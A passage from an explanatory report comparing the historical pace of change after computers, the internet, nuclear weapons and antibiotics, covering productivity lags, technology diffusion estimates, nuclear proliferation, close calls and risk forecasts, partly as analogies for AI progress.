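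Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate the size of this hidden investment. If investors consistently value a firm at more than the cost of its recorded assets, part of the difference may be the value of its software-related know-how and methods. After adding the hidden assets that go with software and computers, they put total factor productivity in the United States 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The method depends on share prices being right. Shares can also be expensive because a firm has little competition or because investors are too excited, and the method would count some of that excess as hidden capital.

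The J-curve is also hard to test while productivity is still low, because heavy spending and weak results can come first whether or not a technology eventually raises productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the recent slowdown, including that the new technologies may be less promising than people think. David, who favored a similar account of computers, warned that firms also spend money on approaches that lead nowhere. Weak early productivity is therefore compatible with a later boom but is not evidence that one is coming.

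### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, illustrated the puzzle with total factor productivity in the United States, which grew by about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 but by only 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989.

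Faulty statistics could explain only part of this. One suspicion was that the economy had shifted toward services such as finance, whose output is hard to measure. In each of two calculations David reported, that shift accounted for only about 12 percent of the slowdown in output per hour. Another explanation was that there were still too few computers to matter. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware generated about 0.9 percent of national income and software 0.7 percent. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and the stock of software by 15 percent. Multiplying each growth rate by the corresponding share of income gives a combined contribution to economic growth of only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

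David preferred to say that the change was still at an early stage. Computers provided less than 0.6 percent of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979 and nearly 14 percent in 1990, roughly the stage that factory electrification had reached soon after 1900. The computer share grew by about 26 percent a year from 1979 to 1997, as did the share of factory power from motors inside the plant from 1899 to 1914. However, this match depends on which motors are counted. If the measure covers all electric drive in manufacturing, electricity took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 percent, while computers took 18. David chose the narrower measure because those motors were associated with the productivity gains, but the match is still only weak evidence that the two technologies spread at the same pace.

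The comparison also cannot explain why the productivity slowdown began. By 1979 the slowdown was about a decade old, and computers were still a tiny part of firms' equipment. The costs of reorganizing around computers may help explain why computers did not end the slowdown sooner, but something else must have started it.

David also thought that the way the personal computer had developed did little for measured output. Firms bought general-purpose computers and software, which improved the look of reports and presentations but seldom changed how a department worked. Each new version of the software had more features and needed a faster computer. Some improvements, such as 24-hour telephone reservations for airlines, helped customers but did not appear in the output figures.

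### The internet boom and what outlasted it

From about 1995 to about 2004, output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3 percent a year, about twice the rate of the previous two decades. Growth then fell back below 1.5 percent. Productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, which are mostly rich, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022), a presentation of joint research. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.2 percent between 2005 and 2021.

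Home internet was still spreading when the surge ended, so its growth does not closely match the timing of the surge. According to Census Bureau surveys, 18 percent of households had internet access at home in 1997, about half in 2001 and 72 percent in 2011. Much of the gain came from the companies that made chips and computers, which improved very quickly, and from wholesalers and retailers that used computers to manage their stock and deliveries. The gain in the 1920s had broader sources, as nearly every branch of manufacturing sped up.

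The gains from computers and the internet also ended sooner than those from electricity. David and Wright trace an era of high growth from the 1920s into the 1970s, whereas the surge linked to computers and the internet lasted about a decade. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that industry and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, though they considered information technology more revolutionary in technical terms. Perhaps computers matter less to economic growth than electricity did, or perhaps a second wave was still to come. Estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues imply that hidden investment led official figures to understate American productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. Growth in output per hour had fallen by about 1.5 points, so most of the slowdown would remain even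 if the earlier figures needed no correction.

Investors had expected much faster change. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, lost 78 percent of its value by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Many online retailers and telephone companies went bankrupt. But households kept connecting to the internet throughout, and the 2001 recession was short and mild by historical standards. A financial crash therefore need not stop a technology from spreading. The boom and crash fit the definition of muddling through, although many people lost their savings or their jobs.

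A few industries changed much faster than the economy as a whole. American sales of recorded music peaked in 1999, the year the file-sharing service Napster appeared, and had halved by about 2012. Newspapers' advertising income fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $25 billion in 2012, as advertisers moved to websites that charged little or nothing for an ad. The number of newsroom employees at American newspapers fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. These declines took about a decade or less, so they met or nearly met the threshold for abrupt change.

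A person selling a used car could switch from a printed newspaper notice to a website in an afternoon, and new companies ran the websites, so nobody had to wait for publishers to reorganize. Switching a steam-powered factory to unit drive was much harder because the factory had to be rebuilt. The newspapers' lost advertising barely showed in the national accounts, because even at its peak newspaper advertising came to less than half a percent of American output. That share understates what many towns lost when their local papers closed, and economic growth alone does not measure changes of this kind.

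### How economists estimate adoption lags

Electricity and the internet are two cases, observed mostly in one rich country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. Records seldom show when the first steamship or telephone arrived in each country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from how each technology's use grew.

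Their model assumes that a country adopts a technology as a series of versions, each adding less to what the country can do than the one before. After adjusting for income growth, use therefore rises rapidly when the technology arrives and then more slowly. A curve that is steep but flattening fast suggests that the technology arrived recently, and one that has already flattened suggests that it arrived early. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft of the paper, shows how this works for steam and motor ships. They first estimated the shape of the curve from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and then found the arrival date that best fitted each other country. The estimated arrival dates for ships were 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

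The dates are approximate. The draft discarded nearly a third of its 1,278 combinations of country and technology because the curve put adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention, and another 51 because the estimates were too imprecise. Noisy data caused some of these failures, and upheavals such as civil wars caused others. The draft's remaining lags averaged 47 years but had a median of 35, because a group of very late adopters pulled up the average. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries accounted for 18 percent.

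A working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, extends this research to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including mobile networks and renewable energy. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, find an average lag of 41 years, with these differences among technologies:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
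| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

A country can adopt a technology without using it much. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) separated the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to reach a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much the country then uses it, after allowing for income. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in adoption lags but fell further behind in intensity of use. Differences in lags explain a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the widening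 in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that the two together account for 80 percent of the income divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820.

In newer data, developing economies use a technology on average about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, but the figure is about 28 percent for telephones and 24 percent for cars. Fink and colleagues estimate that a typical country got its first cars about four decades after their invention, but in much of the world few people could use one. A forecast that a technology will reach every country in a few years may therefore be right and still be little help in predicting how soon those countries' economies will change.

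### Do technologies spread faster now?

Adoption lags partly support the common claim that each new technology spreads faster than the last. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, on average. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so if the estimate is right, the acceleration began long before computers. Fink and colleagues find that the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, or about two-thirds over a century. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries that used a technology less caught up with those that used it more three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

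But the method makes recent inventions appear to spread faster. 4G networks date from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country can have a measured lag longer than 14 years, and countries that have yet to adopt 4G cannot raise the average. Records that start late can also make the lags for older technologies look too long. For tractors, invented in 1892, the median lag and the 90th and 99th percentiles are all 69 years. For fertilizer, dated to 1910, all three are 51 years. Both lags put the arrival in 1961, probably because the international farming statistics begin that year. Some of these countries had surely used tractors earlier, so the long lag for tractors is partly a product of the records.

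Fink and colleagues report an even stronger acceleration since 1990. The lag shrinks by 0.9 percent for each later year of invention among technologies invented before then, and by 5.7 percent among those invented afterward. However, the later group consists only of the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks. Phone companies could keep many of the same sites and customers with each upgrade, so these are closer to three versions of one technology than to three technologies. For the second generation, usable estimates exist for only 23 of the 110 countries with data. The gap in intensity also appears to reverse for these networks, with developing economies at 135 percent of the advanced level for 4G. But the data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people who don't own a phone.

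Technologies that need a lot of new equipment have not followed the trend as closely. The average lag is 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars, both longer than for passenger aircraft, which were invented at least half a century earlier. Fink and colleagues count the lag for electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but Americans were already driving battery-powered cars around 1900, and counting from then would make the lag much longer.

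Household adoption has not steadily sped up either. About 9 percent of American homes had a television in 1950, and 87 percent had one in 1960. The internet took 14 years to go from 18 to 72 percent, and radio became nearly universal in New York homes in under two decades. A product can spread quickly in any era if it works with what people already have. Television needed only an electrical outlet and a broadcaster within range, and most homes already had electricity by 1950.

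Economic growth seems to depend on how long firms take to reorganize around a technology, but there are only a few cases to go on. Steam engines took about half a century after Watt to raise British productivity noticeably, electricity took about forty years to transform American factories, and the productivity surge of the 1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Each delay is shorter than the one before, but the length of the last depends on the starting date. Counted from the first commercial computers, which went on sale in the early 1950s, it is more than forty years, about as long as electricity's.

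## What followed the invention of nuclear weapons?

The atomic bomb changed war within a month of its first test, whereas electric motors took forty years to transform American factories because firms had to rebuild around them. The United States exploded a test device in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. By the end of the year the two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, and only nine states have them, far fewer than governments once predicted. Scholars disagree about whether good management or luck prevented a nuclear war.

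### A leap in power, but not in cost

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder rated about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive before 1945 rated about 2. The Nagasaki bomb rated about 4,500, even counting the weight of its casing and machinery. Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings over about eleven centuries. At that pace, the eleven further doublings to 4,500 would have taken over 6,000 years. The fitted curve in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and still more than 3,000 without the early gunpowder figure. After the hydrogen bomb, the best weapons rated about 5 million by 1960, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015).

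Nuclear weapons did not make explosive power cheaper at first. Before the Nagasaki flight, the pilot put the cost of his bomb at about $25 million. In 2014 dollars, that is $335 million, or about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT at 1920 prices. Spreading the cost of the factories and research over the nine bombs the United States had built by mid-1946 raises the figure to about $111,000 a ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Costs later fell sharply, and a 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons implies about $400 a ton.

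Air forces care more about destroying a target than about tons of TNT. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace notes that an atomic attack needs one plane and crew where an ordinary raid needs many, so the cost of delivering an attack may have fallen more sharply than the cost of the explosive. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano (2018) compares the bomb with the firebombing of cities, which by one estimate cost about $10,000 per person killed. He estimates that atomic bombing cost about the same during the war, including development costs, and about a tenth as much by 1950. On this measure, the bomb took several years to overtake older weapons, which is still far faster than most technologies. Christiano presented these figures as rough and invited corrections.

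### Why the leap was so large

Grace's survey of historical jumps lists four features of the bomb that might explain the jump it caused: new physics, enormous spending, late understanding and a threshold.

Physics probably explains most of the jump in explosive power. A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while a nuclear explosive splits the atoms' nuclei, which typically releases about a hundred thousand times more energy for the same weight. As Grace shows in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), even the weakest nuclear source has about a thousand times the energy of the richest chemical fuel, and nothing lies in between. Even a very inefficient nuclear bomb would therefore be far more powerful than TNT. The Hiroshima bomb split less than 2 percent of its uranium and still released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT.

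The threshold is the critical mass. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and keep the reaction going. In a small lump of uranium too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, so engineers could not begin with a tiny bomb and improve it. Grace weighed this differently in two 2015 articles on the jump. In January she argued that the critical mass explained only a minute part of the jump, because physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. In February she argued that the critical mass ruled out feeble weapons, so a jump was bound to come whenever anyone built a bomb. A reader objected that engineers can make weak ones, such as the Davy Crockett, an American battlefield weapon with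 the force of about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Late understanding and heavy spending affected when the bomb arrived more than how much stronger it was than earlier explosives. Most physicists came to think a bomb was feasible around 1939, when a world war was starting and governments would pay almost anything for a decisive weapon. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, roughly 1 percent of a year's national output. About 90 percent of that went to factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. In peacetime the same work might have taken decades, but the first bomb would still have been thousands of times stronger than TNT. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and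 so warns against treating the bomb as a sign that AI will advance as abruptly.

### The American monopoly

Only the United States had the bomb until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. Christiano thinks a four-year lead in nuclear weapons gives a country a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to impose its will on rivals, but that other technologies would require a much longer lead.

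Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear lead while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and favored attacking before it could build an arsenal. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the West threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons. In August 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war "to compel cooperation for peace". President Harry Truman's administration disowned the speech, and within days Truman told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war. The Air Force also suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

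Several commenters on Christiano's post doubt that such a war would have worked. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948. Its bombers were slow, and Soviet jet fighters might have shot many of them down. The attack also would not have stopped the Soviet army from invading Western Europe. American leaders also did not know how long their monopoly would last. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before the government had confirmed it, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

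Diplomacy also failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, but planned to keep its own bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union refused. The American monopoly therefore ended without a war or an agreement, partly because bombs took much longer to make than to invent. One commenter contrasts this with software, which anyone can copy once it exists, and concludes that the bomb is a poor analogy for AI.

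### Nine states instead of twenty-five

The table gives the year of each state's first nuclear test, except for Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

| State | Year | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | |
| France | 1960 | |
| China | 1964 | |
| Israel | 1967 | Built in secret |
| India | 1974 | Described as peaceful; weapons tests followed in 1998 |
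| Pakistan | 1998 | Probably able to build a bomb since the 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 | |

South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by 1996.

Politicians and analysts expected nuclear weapons to spread much faster than they did. In a debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). Five nations had one by then. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) reports that in March 1963, as president, he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and perhaps as many as 25 later in the 1970s. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975. After India's test, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to follow,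 according to the history site Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic.

More careful forecasters also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that small groups of specialists and other forecasters made in 1988 and 1997 about some twenty countries that might seek the bomb. Over 25 years, five of the 42 predictions, or 12 percent, concerned a country that went on to test weapons openly. Both groups overestimated the danger, but the specialists did so less. The same forecasters underestimated how often national borders would change, so general pessimism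 doesn't explain the error. Pelopidas (2011) suggests one source of it. He argues that both optimists and pessimists assumed that the number of nuclear powers naturally rises over time. Forecasters who assume this pay too little attention to countries that considered the bomb and decided against it.

Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because the material for them is scarce. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs uranium in which that share is about 90 percent. Raising the concentration takes large plants with unusual equipment. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor to produce it and a chemical plant to extract it. Any country with competent physicists could learn the principle of the bomb after 1945, but few could make the fuel without other governments noticing.

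The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognizes as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. Other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work toward disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program as a member before the 1991 Gulf War.

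It is hard to say how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because many countries that joined had little wish for a bomb. American pressure and protection also mattered. In the 1970s, the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for their defense, to abandon weapons programs. Most of the technologies in Comin and Hobijn's study spread as fast as buyers could afford and use them. Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because the states that had them worked to keep others from getting them. Those states' own arsenals grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to about 70,000 in 1986.

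### Three close calls

The world came close to nuclear war several times. In a report, Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville examined 60 incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war. Three of the best-known incidents had different causes.

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew did not know that the charges were signals. It was above 45 degrees Celsius inside, the batteries were running down, and the submarine had lost contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard and talked him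 out of it, and B-59 surfaced. Accounts differ about when this happened and how close Savitsky came to firing.

On November 9, 1979, computer screens at the American air defense headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without him on board. Officers checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars, saw no missiles, and judged the alarm false within minutes. Someone had loaded a training program into the live warning system, and the screens were showing its simulated attack. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused more false warnings.

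On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were unusually hostile. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

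Independent sensors showed that the 1979 alarm was false, as the system's designers had intended them to. In 1962 and 1983 more depended on one officer's judgment, although other people would still have had to act before a nuclear war began. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done in 1983 if he had reported an attack.

### Deterrence, institutions or luck?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic argument for deterrence. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* summarizes it: leaders of nuclear states know how destructive a war between them would be, so they are extremely reluctant to fight each other. Waltz even thought that the spread of nuclear weapons was not necessarily bad. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for four decades without fighting each other directly, which fits his view. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile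 bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. Their restraint also fits his view, but the fighting shows that nuclear weapons do not always prevent attacks on a nuclear state's territory.

Deterrence has also failed against states without nuclear weapons. Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses*, a blog post critical of nuclear weapons, cites the attacks on Israeli forces in 1973 and on the British Falkland Islands in 1982. Waltz's defenders can answer that neither attack threatened the survival of a nuclear state. On that view, deterrence protects only against the largest wars, which are also the rarest, so there is little evidence to test this claim.

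Other writers give more credit to institutions and habits that developed after scares. In 1963, a year after the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The United States put electronic locks on many of its weapons so that a local commander could not use them without a code. From 1972 the two governments signed a series of treaties that limited their missiles. These small corrections after each warning were muddling through in Lindblom's sense. But Lindblom's method depends on mistakes being small enough to learn from, and governments could learn from the close calls only because none of them became a war.

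The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents in the American nuclear arsenal for his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He had expected to find a very reliable organization but found a long series of near-accidents, some of them caused by the safety measures. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. Sagan argues that complex systems fail in ways nobody can foresee, and that extra safeguards add to the complexity.

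In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas argues that the outcome of some crises did not depend on anyone's control, and that scholars and officials treat the absence of disaster as proof that control worked. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, similarly concluded that luck had prevented nuclear war.

John Mueller gives little credit to either deterrence or luck. His 1988 article, *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the great powers from fighting even without the bomb. He also argues that alarm about nuclear weapons has done more harm since 1945 than the weapons themselves. But reluctance to start a war does not prevent accidents, and the close calls of 1979 and 1983 happened even though nobody wanted war.

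The disagreement is largely about how likely each close call was to become a war. A commenter on Christiano's post warns against relying on these stories, because each side wanted to look ready to strike back at once and had reason to hide the extra checks that would slow a launch. Governments also had reason to hide accidents, so the public record could understate the danger as easily as overstate it. The same commenter notes that if the Cold War had a 90 percent chance of ending in total nuclear war, the early attack von Neumann proposed might have been the lesser evil, but if deterrence made such a war very unlikely, the proposal was madness. Eight decades without nuclear war are consistent with either a very low yearly risk or a moderate risk and some luck.

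### What forecasters think the risk is

Nuclear weapons were used in war twice in one month of 1945 and have not been used in war since. That record alone gives little basis for estimating the risk of nuclear war, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, acknowledges in a paper on the effects of nuclear war that cites "profound uncertainty" (NTI, 2025). Researchers have therefore asked people for their judgment. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of specialists, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A sample of the American public said 10 percent.

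The table compares these answers with earlier ones that Williams and colleagues collected, and with an estimate in *Nuclear weapons* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. The last column converts each answer to a constant yearly rate.

| Who answered | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
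| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut world population by a tenth by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 80,000 Hours | A nuclear war within 100 years | 20–50% | 0.2–0.7% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since a single bomb in combat is likelier than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. But the experts and superforecasters in 2024 answered the same question, and their estimates still differed fivefold. Small yearly risks add up over time. If the yearly risk *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1 percent yearly risk, the example Tetlock and colleagues give, becomes 63 percent over a century. The experts' rate of about 0.24 percent becomes 21 percent,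 and the superforecasters' rate becomes about 5 percent.

Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study when forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists exaggerated less than the others. So there is no good reason to dismiss the higher figure as expert exaggeration. Neither group has a record of predicting nuclear wars, because none have occurred. The 2024 sample also came mostly from the United States, Western Europe and South Asia, with few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

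The participants' reasons resemble the scholars' arguments. Those with low estimates trusted deterrence, safety mechanisms and the rationality of most governments. Those with high estimates mentioned current wars, new weapons, the spread of nuclear arms and the weakening of arms control. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The experts thought a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis would cut the risk by a quarter, but they gave it only a 15 percent chance of being created. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), which summarizes the research, reports that participants thought a promise never to use nuclear weapons first mattered less.

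### Arms control in 2026

Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for most of the time from 1972 until February 2026, when the last of them, New START, expired. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement, but President Donald Trump turned the offer down. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months. By December no negotiations had begun.

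The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. That is about a sixth of the 1986 peak, but SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on high alert. In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

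On November 19 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration does not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals, which China has always refused to join because, it says, its own arsenal is much smaller. The three governments had made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, together with Britain and France. Those five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says the talks have produced no tangible results on disarmament. A forecaster who expects the peace of the past eight decades to last another two is therefore assuming that it did not depend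 on the treaties that have lapsed.

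## What followed the arrival of antibiotics?

Antibiotics, the drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from growing, came into general use in the same decade as nuclear weapons. Their danger, which emerged more slowly, is that using them breeds bacteria they cannot kill. American deaths from infection had been falling for decades before doctors had drugs for the most common infections, and they fell about three times as fast afterward.

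### Deaths were already falling

The US death rate from infectious diseases fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980. *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States* (Armstrong, Conn and Pinner, 1999) traces this decline through national death records and reports that it was rapid in its middle phase.

| Period | Deaths per 100,000 at the start | Deaths per 100,000 at the end | Average yearly fall |
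|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1937 | 797 | 283 | 2.8% |
| 1937–1952 | 283 | 75 | 8.2% |
| 1952–1980 | 75 | 36 | 2.3% |

About two-thirds of the total fall in the death rate came before 1937, when drugs against common bacterial infections first reached large numbers of American patients. The drug years look more important in proportional terms, because the rate fell by a factor of 2.8 in the 37 years before 1937 and by a factor of 3.8 in the 15 years after.

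Economists traditionally credited the early decline in deaths to rising incomes and better food, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. Later work gave more credit to public health, and the economist Dora Costa calls water filtration and chlorination the biggest contributor to the fall in infant deaths. But the economists Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees, whose study of 25 large American cities the brief summarizes, found that clean water, sewage treatment and milk standards together explained little of the fall in deaths between 1900 and 1940. All of these possible causes spread slowly, city by city or household by household.

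Even in the fast phase, a typical year brought no sudden drop. An annual fall of 8.2 percent equals about three years of progress at the earlier rate of 2.8 percent, so each year put the country only two years further ahead of its old trend. Over the whole phase, though, the fall from 283 to 75 took 15 years instead of the roughly 47 it would have taken at the earlier rate.

### What sulfa drugs did

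The fast phase began with sulfa drugs, synthetic chemicals that stop bacteria from multiplying. German researchers announced the first one in 1935, and American doctors were using them widely by 1937, several years before penicillin became available. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) estimated how many deaths sulfa drugs prevented.

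Deaths from infectious disease were already falling before sulfa drugs arrived, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the drugs' effect. The economists therefore compared diseases that sulfa drugs could treat, such as pneumonia, scarlet fever and the infections that killed women after childbirth, with diseases the drugs could not treat, such as tuberculosis. Better food or housing should reduce deaths from both groups, so any extra fall in deaths from the treatable diseases after 1937 probably came from the drugs.

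Suppose deaths from a treatable disease fall by 40 percent over six years, while deaths from an untreatable one fall by 15 percent. If both would have declined at the same pace without the drugs, the treatable disease would have killed about 85 people for every 100 it killed before. It killed 60, so the drugs cut its deaths by about 29 percent. Nobody can test that assumption by direct observation. The economists also checked whether each disease's trend changed when the drugs arrived.

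"Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality" estimates that between 1937 and 1943 sulfa drugs cut maternal deaths by 24 to 36 percent, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 percent, and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 percent. But the drugs reduced deaths from all causes by only 2 to 3 percent and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. American life expectancy rose by about three years over the same period, so most of the gain had other causes. Later drugs help explain why the rapid decline in infectious disease deaths lasted until 1952. Tuberculosis, which sulfa drugs could not treat, declined sharply only after 1945, around the time the first antibiotic against it appeared.

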